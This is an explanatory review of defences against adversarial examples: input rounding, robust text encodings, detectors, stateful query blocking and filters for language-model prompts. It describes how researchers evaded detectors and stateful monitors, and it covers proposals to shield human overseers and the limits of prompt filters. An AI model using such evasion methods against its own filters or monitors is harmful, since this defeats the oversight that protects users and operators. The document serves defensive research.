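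Rounding can also magnify a small change. Xu and colleagues describe an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51, so a person sees plain grey. Rounding to one bit turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, so an attacker can feed the model any black-and-white picture. The detector would probably catch this image, because the model's outputs before and after rounding would differ.

### Attacks that allowed for the squeezing

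In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed attacks for each squeezer and for an early version of the detector. They followed the gradient of the model without rounding, and after each step they rounded the image to check whether the model misclassified it. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. Every attack succeeded on every image with the settings below. The figures are the average ℓ2 size of the change.

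| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector with both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding forced the attacker to make a change about three times as large on MNIST and four times on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change of 0.945 is still small, about four brightness steps per value if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values. Smoothing made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, the detector gave the adversarial images a lower average score (0.168) than the unaltered ones (0.225), so it rated the adversarial images as more normal.

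Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper, where they tested He and colleagues' attack against a better digit classifier with a much stricter threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of digits, often by making them unrecognisable, but on 1% when they capped the change at 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST. Choosing the cut-off between black and white at random reduced the 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three cut-offs at once raised it again to 46.5%. They ran all these tests on digits only.

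*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) tested the detector on colour photographs, using standard attacks that were not adapted to it. Sharma and Chen made these attacks stronger, for example by requiring the model to prefer the wrong label by a wider margin. As they raised this margin from 10 to 70, the rate at which Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack evaded the CIFAR-10 detector rose from 32% to 100%. An attack that took repeated gradient steps also reached 100% while changing no value by more than 0.07, or 18 brightness steps. The 85% detection rate had therefore depended on the weak settings of the original attacks. On digits, the attacks that worked changed at least one pixel by more than 0.6 on average, twice the usual limit.

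### Why digits are easier than photographs

Rounding protects digits much better than photographs because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, far from the boundary between the two. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested rounding on both kinds of image with attacks that used approximated gradients. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, rounding to two levels raised an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 0% to 75%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of only up to 2/255, rounding to eight levels raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95% to 84%. Retraining the model on rounded images brought accuracy under attack up to 28%. For a robustly trained model attacked with changes of up to 8/255, rounding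 to eight levels raised accuracy only from 45.5% to 46.8%.

Chen and colleagues also tried colour palettes chosen to suit each dataset, but these did little better on photographs. A palette with only a few widely spaced colours removes detail the classifier needs, which lowers accuracy, while a larger palette has neighbouring colours so close that a tiny change moves a pixel from one to the next. The roughly four million distinct colours in CIFAR-10 form no clearly separate groups, so no palette avoids both problems.

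By their count, an attacker can switch 47 of the 784 pixels in a typical digit, which gives 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) rounded versions. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph with a palette of 300 colours has 300²⁷⁶ (about 10⁶⁸⁴).

When the number of possible inputs is small enough, testing the model on all of them can certify its robustness. Chen and colleagues listed the levels each pixel could reach within the budget, then ran the model on every combination. If the model was right every time, no attack within the budget could succeed on that image. Combining rounding with a robustly trained classifier, they certified 96.43% of test digits at a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method. At 0.3 they certified only 4.31%, because nearly all the other digits had more than 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations, the most they would check. The attacks they tried at 0.3 left accuracy at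 about 97%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 4.31% and that figure.

Thermometer encoding, which writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, was meant to stop the model from adding up many small changes in a nearly linear way. It has the same weakness as rounding, because a ten-level thermometer still rounds each value to one of ten levels. By the same calculation as before, its nine boundaries leave about 10⁵²² variants of a 32 by 32 image at 8/255, more than three-bit rounding does. Chen and colleagues expected the encoding to fail on CIFAR-10 for this reason, and Athalye and colleagues had already broken it there.

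### Fewer numbers instead of fewer levels

Rounding limits the values that each input number can take, but the model still receives as many numbers. Another option, which has some theoretical support, is to give the model fewer numbers, for example by shrinking the picture.

For a small attack under an ℓ∞ budget, the loss rises by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. In the linear example with fixed weights, the equivalent sum grew in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Neural networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, roughly 1/√n in size, to keep their internal signals at a sensible level. The sum then grows as n × 1/√n = √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves this rate for many standard architectures. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 192 times as many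 inputs as an MNIST digit, so on this theory an attack with the same ε has about 14 times the effect.

The proof covers networks at the start of training and attacks small enough for the gradient to predict their effect, so it may not hold for trained networks. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) tested the idea by training a simple linear model on enlarged MNIST digits. The larger versions were more vulnerable, even though enlarging a picture adds no information. But the paper reports that the effect of size can disappear with a correction to the loss function or with robust training, which slightly lowers ordinary accuracy. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the number of inputs.

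*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested several kinds of network on a wide range of image sizes. Adversarial examples were consistently easier to make for larger images, and the extra change needed to get a chosen false label shrank. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

Using smaller images is unlikely to be enough by itself to prevent adversarial examples. MNIST digits have only 784 pixels each, and the undefended classifier that Chen and colleagues attacked still got none of the attacked digits right.

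### Misspelled words

Text gives a better example of a small input space. In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues considered an attacker who may put one typo in each word. The attacker can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but cannot change the first or last letter. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, and film reviews in one of the test collections averaged about 10⁹⁷ versions each.

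Jones and colleagues reduced these numbers by grouping words that an attacker could make look alike and giving the model only each group's code. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". If they share a code, the model doesn't have to distinguish between them. The team sorted the 100,000 most common words into groups and used the most common word in each group as its code. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, and any other unknown string gets a special code.

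Larger groups give more protection but lose more meaning. If every word had the same code, typos would have no effect and the model would learn nothing. The strictest version puts two words in the same group whenever a chain of shared typos connects them, so "at" ends up with "about" because each shares a typo with "abet". A second version splits some of these groups, which keeps common words apart but means a few rare words may have typos with different codes.

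This worked because each sentence had few possible encodings. For 66% of the film reviews, all the permitted misspellings led to a single encoding, and most of the rest had fewer than nine. The team could therefore run the model on every encoding and calculate its robust accuracy exactly. The team counted the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 encodings as failures. The table gives averages over six language tasks for BERT, a widely used language model at the time.

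| System | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy with adversarial typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | At most 6.6% |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | At most 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings (second version) | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first two figures in the last column are upper limits, because they come from a search that covered only a tiny fraction of the misspellings. The 71.3% figure accounts for all of them, so no attack limited to the permitted typos can reduce it, but the system loses 10 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary text.

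Robust encodings are a form of cleaning, since the system accepts every input. The number of possible sentences remains huge, but an attacker can reach only a small number of encodings from any one of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover a spammer who writes a new message from scratch or an attacker who adds whole sentences. Jones and colleagues say that added sentences would be harder to handle in this way.

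### Small questions for an overseer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed limiting inputs even more strictly to protect the judgement of an overseer, a person who teaches an AI system by answering its questions and evaluating its work. The overseer would see only queries from a small, fixed set. Christiano worried that some inputs, perhaps a threat or a persuasive but wrong argument, would make even a careful overseer behave badly. A system trained to imitate the overseer would inherit the same weakness.

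He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ possible queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know at what size between these attacks would start to appear. Specifying one query takes about 27 bits in the smaller set and 100 bits in the larger. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two arbitrary words give 10⁸ combinations and seven give 10²⁸. He guessed both limits, since he had no experiments to base them on.

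The table compares these sets with the earlier examples, for a machine that tests a million inputs a second.

| Set of inputs | Size | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings of one sentence, at Jones and colleagues' limit | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| Queries that Christiano thought safe | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| Misspellings of "the movie was miserable" | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 7 minutes |
| Black-and-white versions of a typical digit | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 years |
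| Queries that Christiano thought unsafe | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |
| Misspellings of an average film review | 10⁹⁷ | 3 × 10⁸³ years |
| Variants of a 32 by 32 image, three bits per value | 10⁴⁰⁶ | 3 × 10³⁹² years |
| Variants of the same image without rounding | 10³⁷⁸⁰ | 3 × 10³⁷⁶⁶ years |

People are much slower. By Christiano's estimate, someone who generated and judged a query every 30 seconds would complete about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would need 50 years to get through 10⁸ queries. He expected people deliberately looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which could cut the time to between three weeks and five years.

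Useful questions are usually longer than two words, so the overseer has to split them. To process a sentence, one copy of the overseer receives a message such as "the sentence with this list of words", in which the list is only a pointer. That copy asks other copies about single words and passes their answers on without reading them. Christiano also tried a game in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge cannot see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends that with a claim about the lines forming one ear, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed the honest debater could win quite easily. If so, the judge never has to look at more than one pixel, even though there are 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images.

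The main drawback is lost ability. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the proposal, gave the example of translation. Translators rely on a feel for whole sentences, learned from experience, that they cannot explain as a series of small steps. Christiano accepted this and said that after enough splitting the group might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped that it could still learn to use outside experts safely. But people would first have to work out explicit methods for many things they now do by intuition.

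Splitting can also introduce errors. Suppose the overseer divides "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user want?" and "Which action best achieves that?". Both questions sound harmless, but the second copy may pursue a slightly wrong description of the user's wishes much too literally, so the group behaves badly even though each copy has behaved well.

Testing every small query also leaves the combinations untested. A 1,000-word message splits into 500 two-word pieces, each from a set of 10⁸, but the attacker chooses the whole message from 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Images have the same problem, because even two levels per pixel allow an enormous number of pictures. Christiano hoped that the copies could make such attacks harder by varying how they split and phrased their questions, but he recognised that a bad argument might stay convincing however finely they divided it. He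 later concluded that this way of splitting questions could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

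## Rejecting inputs that look abnormal

Many applications cannot require a signature on every input or limit inputs to a list short enough to test. They can instead use a detector, which lets users submit anything and rejects only the inputs that look adversarial. Feature squeezing, for example, compares a model's predictions before and after simplifying an image. A detector can work only if adversarial examples have some measurable difference from ordinary inputs that the attacker cannot remove.

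### What detectors look for

An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it has learned. If it has learned ten digits, it labels even random noise as one of the ten. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, demonstrated the problem with three-pixel images. Two neighbouring pixels formed either a downward ramp, with brightness near 2/3 and then 1/3, or an upward ramp. All possible images fill a cube, and real ramps occupy a few small regions of it. Ordinary training divided the whole cube between "up" and "down", and parts of the boundary ran close to real ramps. Roos then added images of random noise with a third label, "null", and the regions for the two ramps shrank to fit closely around the real examples.

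Random noise alone is not enough to train the null class for digits, because there are over 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of that size and random samples rarely fall near a digit. Roos therefore also made null images by averaging two different digits, and by cutting digits into tiles and shuffling the tiles. The best models kept about 99% accuracy on ordinary digits and put nearly all the adversarial examples in the null class. But Roos made those examples with the fast gradient sign method on a model that had no null training, so the result doesn't show that the defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

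Some detectors measure an input's distance from the training data instead. Kernel density estimation uses the classifier's last hidden layer, which turns an image x into a list of numbers, h(x). If the classifier labels x as a cat, the detector computes

density(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖²/σ²) over the training cats s.

A term is close to 1 when x resembles that training cat and close to 0 when it doesn't, and σ sets how quickly its value falls with distance. The detector rejects images with a low density.

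Some defences use statistical tests to detect abnormal inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most and ranks them. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found that adversarial digits varied unusually far in the lowest-ranked directions, where real digits hardly vary. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, estimates whether two sets of images came from the same source, so it works only on batches of images.

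A detector can also check how stable the classifier's answer is. The dropout method runs the classifier many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and computes

U(x) = (average of ‖p‖²) − ‖average of p‖²,

where p is the list of class probabilities from one run. If two runs both give (1, 0), U is 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector refuses images with a high U, on the theory that random changes to the network disturb a wrong answer more easily than a right one.

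### Ten detectors, all evaded

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. They first ran their own ℓ2 attack on the classifier, ignoring the detector, and then designed an attack for each detector with full knowledge of it. Where it was informative, they also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector but not its parameters. The table covers six of the ten detectors, and its last column gives the average ℓ2 change needed without the detector and with it.

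| What the detector examines | Attack that ignored the detector | Change needed by the attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| The image, using an extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% of digits | 2.05 → 2.26 (digits) |
| The image, using a second network | About 98% accurate on digits | 2.05 → 2.31 (digits) |
| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network | Caught 81% of photographs, but refused 28% of ordinary ones | 0.169 → 0.227 (photographs) |
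| Density of similar training images | Worked on digits, failed on photographs | 2.05 → 3.81 (digits) |
| Stability under dropout | Caught 75% of digits and 95% of photographs | 2.05 → 3.68 (digits); five times larger, at 1.1 (photographs) |
| A blurred copy of the image | Blurring undid 80% of attacks on digits | No increase |

People begin to notice the changes to a digit at about 3.8, but even a change of 1.1 to a photograph was invisible.

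The method for evading a second network is simple. Let the classifier give scores Z₁ to Z_N for its N classes, and let D be the detector's score, which is positive when it would refuse the image. Carlini and Wagner defined a score for one more class,

Z_(N+1) = (1 + D) × max Zᵢ.

When the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra class scores higher exactly when D is positive. The classifier and detector together therefore behave like a single classifier with N + 1 classes, and an attack that works on classifiers also works on the pair. The attacker follows one gradient towards an input that is both misclassified and admissible. Detectors built from a second network were among the least effective of the ten.

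The density detector failed on photographs without any special attack. For 80% of the test photographs, the adversarial version had a higher density than the original, so by this measure it looked more like the training data. On digits, the attack needed only 100 random training images to estimate the density, and it worked equally well with images the defender had not used.

Dropout was the hardest to evade. When Carlini and Wagner combined U with the classifier's scores by the formula above, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Judged by this attempt alone, the defence would have seemed fairly strong. They then fixed many random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them misclassified in the same way. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner still considered dropout the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, because it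 made a white-box attack about as hard as an attack on an unknown model.

The PCA detector failed because it relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST digits. They sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the lowest-ranked directions consist mostly of those pixels. Standard attacks change the border slightly, and the detector picked up those changes. It found no difference between ordinary and adversarial photographs. An attacker can avoid it even on digits by leaving the lowest-ranked directions unchanged.

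Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other half. Against the detector with an extra class, attacks built on the attacker's own copy succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3. The same kind of attack on an undefended model succeeded equally often, with a change of 5.1.

Detectors can also reject too many ordinary inputs. One of the PCA detectors, which examined the classifier's inner layers in several stages, rejected 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary photographs once Carlini and Wagner trained it to catch their attack. Even a much lower rate can be impractical. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector like the third in the table catches 81% of those and rejects 28% of the rest. It stops 81 attacks and rejects 27,972 ordinary inputs, about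 345 for each attack stopped. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked designers to report how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects only 1% of ordinary inputs.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though a very slow one. This is a more general reason to doubt detection than the ten failures, which might mean only that the first ten designs were poor.

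Here a detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust on an ordinary input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. Given such a detector, the slow classifier handles an input z in three steps:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, give its label.
2. If it refuses z, search every input within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and give the label of that input.
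3. If no such input exists, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker turns x into z by moving it at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it refuses z, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search might find a different input, x′, but then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

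where d is the distance. So x′ is also within ε of x, and since the detector accepts x′, its label must be correct. The slow classifier is right in every case. It can fail at ε/2 only on inputs where the detector fails at ε, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

A number line shows why the distance halves. A picture of a cat sits at 0, and ε is 8. The detector accepts inputs between −3 and 3 as cats, rejects everything else out to 8 on either side, and accepts inputs beyond 8 as dogs. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and finds only cats. If the attacker could move it to 5, the search would cover 1 to 9 and might return a dog.

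The same thing happens with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a string such as 010 or 011, which is neither codeword, and knows that an error has occurred. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest codeword. If the sender transmitted 000, this works for 010 but turns 011 into 111. The code therefore corrects only one error, half as many as it detects. In Tramèr's proof, ordinary inputs act as the codewords and the attacker's change acts as the noise.

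The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector, which runs the classifier on an input z, searches everything within ε/2 of z for an input with a different label, and refuses z if it finds one. Suppose this detector accepted some z within ε of an ordinary input x and gave it a wrong label. Then every input within ε/2 of z would have that wrong label, including the point halfway between x and z. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, so the wrong label would contradict the classifier's robustness. The slow detector loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs because it refuses any that lie close to a boundary between classes.

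These searches are impractical because they would cover about 10²⁹³¹ images for a 32 by 32 colour image and a distance of 4/255, but the theorem is still useful for checking published claims. Tramèr argued that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Robust training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it does worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no additional data, so its existence would be a major advance even though nobody could use it.

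Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For each one, he added the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier got wrong, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejected and the share of attacks that it missed, then subtracted the total from 100%. A detector by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% on CIFAR-10, which left a claimed accuracy of at least 56%. Tramèr then compared each result with the best known classifier at half the distance. The table gives five examples, including one by David Miller and colleagues.

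| Detector | Images | Distance | Accuracy claimed with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (ℓ∞) | 76% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | 67% | 54% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% | 79% |

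The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed, usually by a wide margin, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, the detectors' designers had tested them against attacks that were too weak. For digits, Raghuram and colleagues claimed robustness to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn a 3 into an 8.

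Passing the check proves little. The Odds are Odd passed it, but Tramèr and other researchers had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

Certified defences come with proofs, so weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier was right on 39% of images at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results closely fit the theorem's factor of two. However, Tramèr notes that with unlimited computing anyone could certify a classifier by checking every nearby input, so the comparison means less for certified defences.

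The theorem does not prove that robust detectors are impossible, and doubling the distance is a real benefit. The theorem also applies only to distances that satisfy the triangle inequality. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, the size of one connected block of changed pixels, does not satisfy it, because two small patches in opposite corners only fit inside one very large block.

### Why signatures are different

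The theorem counts every adversarial input within the distance, including any that no attacker could find. For most content detectors this makes no practical difference, since an attacker with access to the gradient can usually find the inputs that get through. It matters a great deal for signatures, because finding an input that gets through is computationally infeasible even though such inputs exist.

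Suppose the attacker may change enough of a signed image to alter the picture and replace the signature. Then an adversarial picture with a valid signature exists within the allowed distance, although the attacker could find it only by forging the signature. The signature check is therefore not robust by Tramèr's definition, so a theorem about robust detectors does not apply to it. If someone still built the slow classifier from a signature check, its exhaustive search would also find forged signatures and might return the attacker's picture instead of the original.

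Tramèr also notes that his reduction cannot transfer results based on limited computing power, such as the one by Garg and colleagues, from classifiers to detectors, because the slow classifier uses far more computing than those results allow.

### Deciding what to refuse after seeing the inputs

Tramèr's theorem and the experiments before it concern a detector that the designer fixes in advance and applies to one input at a time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, changed both conditions. Their learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and decides which inputs to refuse only after seeing the batch. The attacker may put anything in the batch, with no limit on how far inputs are perturbed, and may know the training data and the classifier.

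The result is a selective classifier, which consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify:

h|S(x) = h(x) if x is in S, and otherwise refuses.

S is the admissible set. A learner that had to choose S without seeing the test inputs would be easy to defeat. An attacker who found a single misclassified input in S could fill the batch with copies of it, pushing the error rate towards 100%.

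A learner does not need to see the batch when it is learning an interval on a number line. The true rule labels a number positive if it lies between two unknown limits, and negative otherwise. Suppose the training examples are positive at 4, 5 and 6, and negative at 1, 2 and 9. The lower limit must be between 2 and 4, and the upper limit between 6 and 9. The learner can refuse every number in those two gaps and classify all others without error.

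The learner does need the batch if all the training examples are negative. Suppose they are at 1, 3, 6 and 9. The positive interval, if it isn't empty, must lie in a single gap, either between two neighbouring examples or beyond the ends, but the training data doesn't indicate which. If the learner called everything negative, an attacker who knew the true interval could put the whole batch inside it. If it refused every gap, it would refuse almost everything. Given the batch, the learner can refuse only the gaps that contain more than, say, five test inputs, and call the rest negative. Since the interval lies in a single gap, the learner makes at most five errors. It also refuses few ordinary inputs, because with plenty of training data, ordinary inputs are usually rare in any one gap.

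The Rejectron algorithm extends this idea to other kinds of rule:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a second classifier c, of the same kind, that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction τ of the batch, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
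4. Otherwise stop, and classify whatever is left with h.

To find c, the algorithm maximises

(share of the batch on which c and h disagree, not counting refused inputs) − (n + 1) × (share of the training examples on which they disagree),

where n is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs. A single disagreement on the training data costs (n + 1)/n, which is more than c could gain by disagreeing on the entire batch. Any c with a positive score must therefore fit the training data perfectly.

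The proof that errors are rare assumes that the true rule f is one of the classifiers the algorithm can choose from. Both f and h fit the training data, so f is always a candidate for c. If h were wrong on more than a fraction τ of the remaining batch, f would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction τ of the batch. This argument works for any batch, including one chosen by an attacker with unlimited computing power.

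The algorithm refuses few ordinary inputs because it never refuses a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same source as the training examples. It also refuses more than a fraction τ of the batch in each round, so there are fewer than 1/τ rounds, which limits how complicated the refused region can become.

With the best choice of τ, both the error rate and the share of ordinary inputs refused are at most

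√((2d/n)·log₂ 2n) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that this kind of rule can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Apart from the logarithm, the limit is of order √(d/n). With 10,000 examples and δ at 1%, it is about 7.6% for intervals, and with a million examples about 0.9%. In ordinary learning, where the test inputs come from the same source as the training data, the error falls much faster, at a rate of about d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) in general, and that the test batch has to be as large as the training set for the guarantee to hold. A large neural network has so high a VC dimension that the formula promises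 nothing useful.

The guarantee also does not limit how much of the batch the algorithm refuses. If an attacker has replaced 60% of the inputs, the algorithm may refuse slightly more than 60%. Refusing that many is reasonable when the replaced inputs are hostile, but the algorithm treats harmless new inputs the same way. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a model trained on lung scans from before 2019 might refuse scans that show COVID-19. A doctor could find it useful to have those scans grouped as suspicious, but would still have to read them without the model.

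They tested the simplest version of a variant, URejectron, on eight handwritten lower-case letters. It trains a second model to distinguish the training images from the test batch, and refuses images that clearly belong to the batch. In the adversarial test, half of the batch was ordinary letters. The other half repeated one misclassified image of each letter 3,000 times, with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness steps each time. With a suitable threshold, URejectron made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that does not look at the batch, had an error rate of 76.78% on the adversarial set, but only 0.81% when the other half of the batch consisted of capital letters.

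Later tests on deep networks were less encouraging. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tested URejectron on traffic signs and found that it worked as expected against images made by projected gradient descent on another model. However, a different standard attack made almost invisible changes that got past it and caused many errors. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023) reports that the method also performed poorly against a newer attack designed for defences that use the test batch. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because it requires an exact search for c among fairly simple rules, while training a neural network is only an approximate search among very complicated ones.

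This method needs a batch of inputs, which rules out many uses. A website can scan a day's uploads together and send the refused ones to a moderator, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but a self-driving car can't wait for thousands more photographs before braking.

### Blocking runs of similar queries

A service can also use past inputs to judge the latest one. A black-box attacker usually starts from one image and submits thousands of slightly different versions, keeping the changes that help. The sequence looks abnormal even if each version looks normal. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this process instead of the finished adversarial example.

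*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made the idea fast enough for a large service. It rounds an image's pixel values, lays them out in one row, and computes a hash of every run of 20 neighbouring values. A 32 by 32 colour image gives 3,053 hashes. The system keeps the 50 that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint, and refuses the image if too many of them, for instance more than half, match the fingerprint of an earlier query. Each pixel value appears in at most 20 runs, so changing one value alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes and, on average, less than one of the 50 in the fingerprint. The system mixes a secret number into every hash, which prevents the attacker from working out which pixels to change.

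In tests on four image collections, Li and colleagues detected every attack, often within two to six queries, and the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. One attack, which starts from an image of a different class, took more queries to detect, but still fewer than 40 on average. They refused individual queries instead of banning accounts, because attackers can easily open new accounts and a ban is a heavy penalty for a false alarm. The system clears its records every day or two to save space. An attacker could wait for each reset before continuing, but they estimate that the fastest successful attack would then take about three years.

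Li and colleagues had also tested several countermeasures. Three years later, however, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found one that worked. The attacker learns from the system's early refusals how different two images must be to get through, then sends queries that are just different enough, trying again whenever the system refuses one. Feng and colleagues added this method to six standard attacks and tested the modified attacks on four defences, including Blacklight.

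| Images | Best standard attack on Blacklight | Best attack that learned from refusals |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 0% | 100% |

For every combination of defence and image dataset, at least one of the new attacks succeeded 99% of the time or more. Changing the defences' settings did not stop the attacks. They needed more queries than before, but Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at only $1 to $18 at commercial prices.

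A stricter threshold would force the attacker to space queries further apart, but would also refuse more honest users who send similar images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries such a system can detect at a given rate of false alarms. A rule against similar queries is unworkable for some legitimate uses. For example, it would refuse most frames from a fixed camera on a factory line, which sends nearly identical images all day.

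Monitoring queries also does not stop an attacker who prepares an image on a different model and submits it once. Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial vision-language models this way in 2026. Li and colleagues suggested combining Blacklight with a model trained to resist such transferred attacks, so the model itself has to provide part of the protection. Query limits are still worth having because they slow attackers down and add to their expenses, but Feng and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on them alone.

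### A limit on filters for language models

Companies that run language models often screen prompts with a smaller model that needs less computation before the main one reads them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some language models, attackers can easily produce harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. A filter that fast would therefore let through nearly all of the harmful prompts if it let through the harmless ones.

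The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several, and the assumption is fairly standard. The security of signatures also depends on a problem being hard to solve, but here the hardness protects the attacker from the defender.

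The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but we can't tell from it how often filters fail on the models people use. A filter could still work well on a model whose harmful prompts have recognisable features.

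The result also depends on the filter having much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a company with an equally powerful filter that it trusted could use the filter in place of the model. Their reasoning is less convincing for a company that trusts its model fairly well and wants a second check. Such a company could run a filter as large as the model, roughly doubling the computation, and this theorem would not rule out its success. Ball and colleagues also prove two theorems that cover any filter with a practical running time, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, through a shared secret or a published key.

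They conclude that nobody can make a model safe using only external filters, without access to its internal workings. The theorems support only the narrower claim that no method of building fast filters can work for every possible model.

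## Training the model to withstand attack

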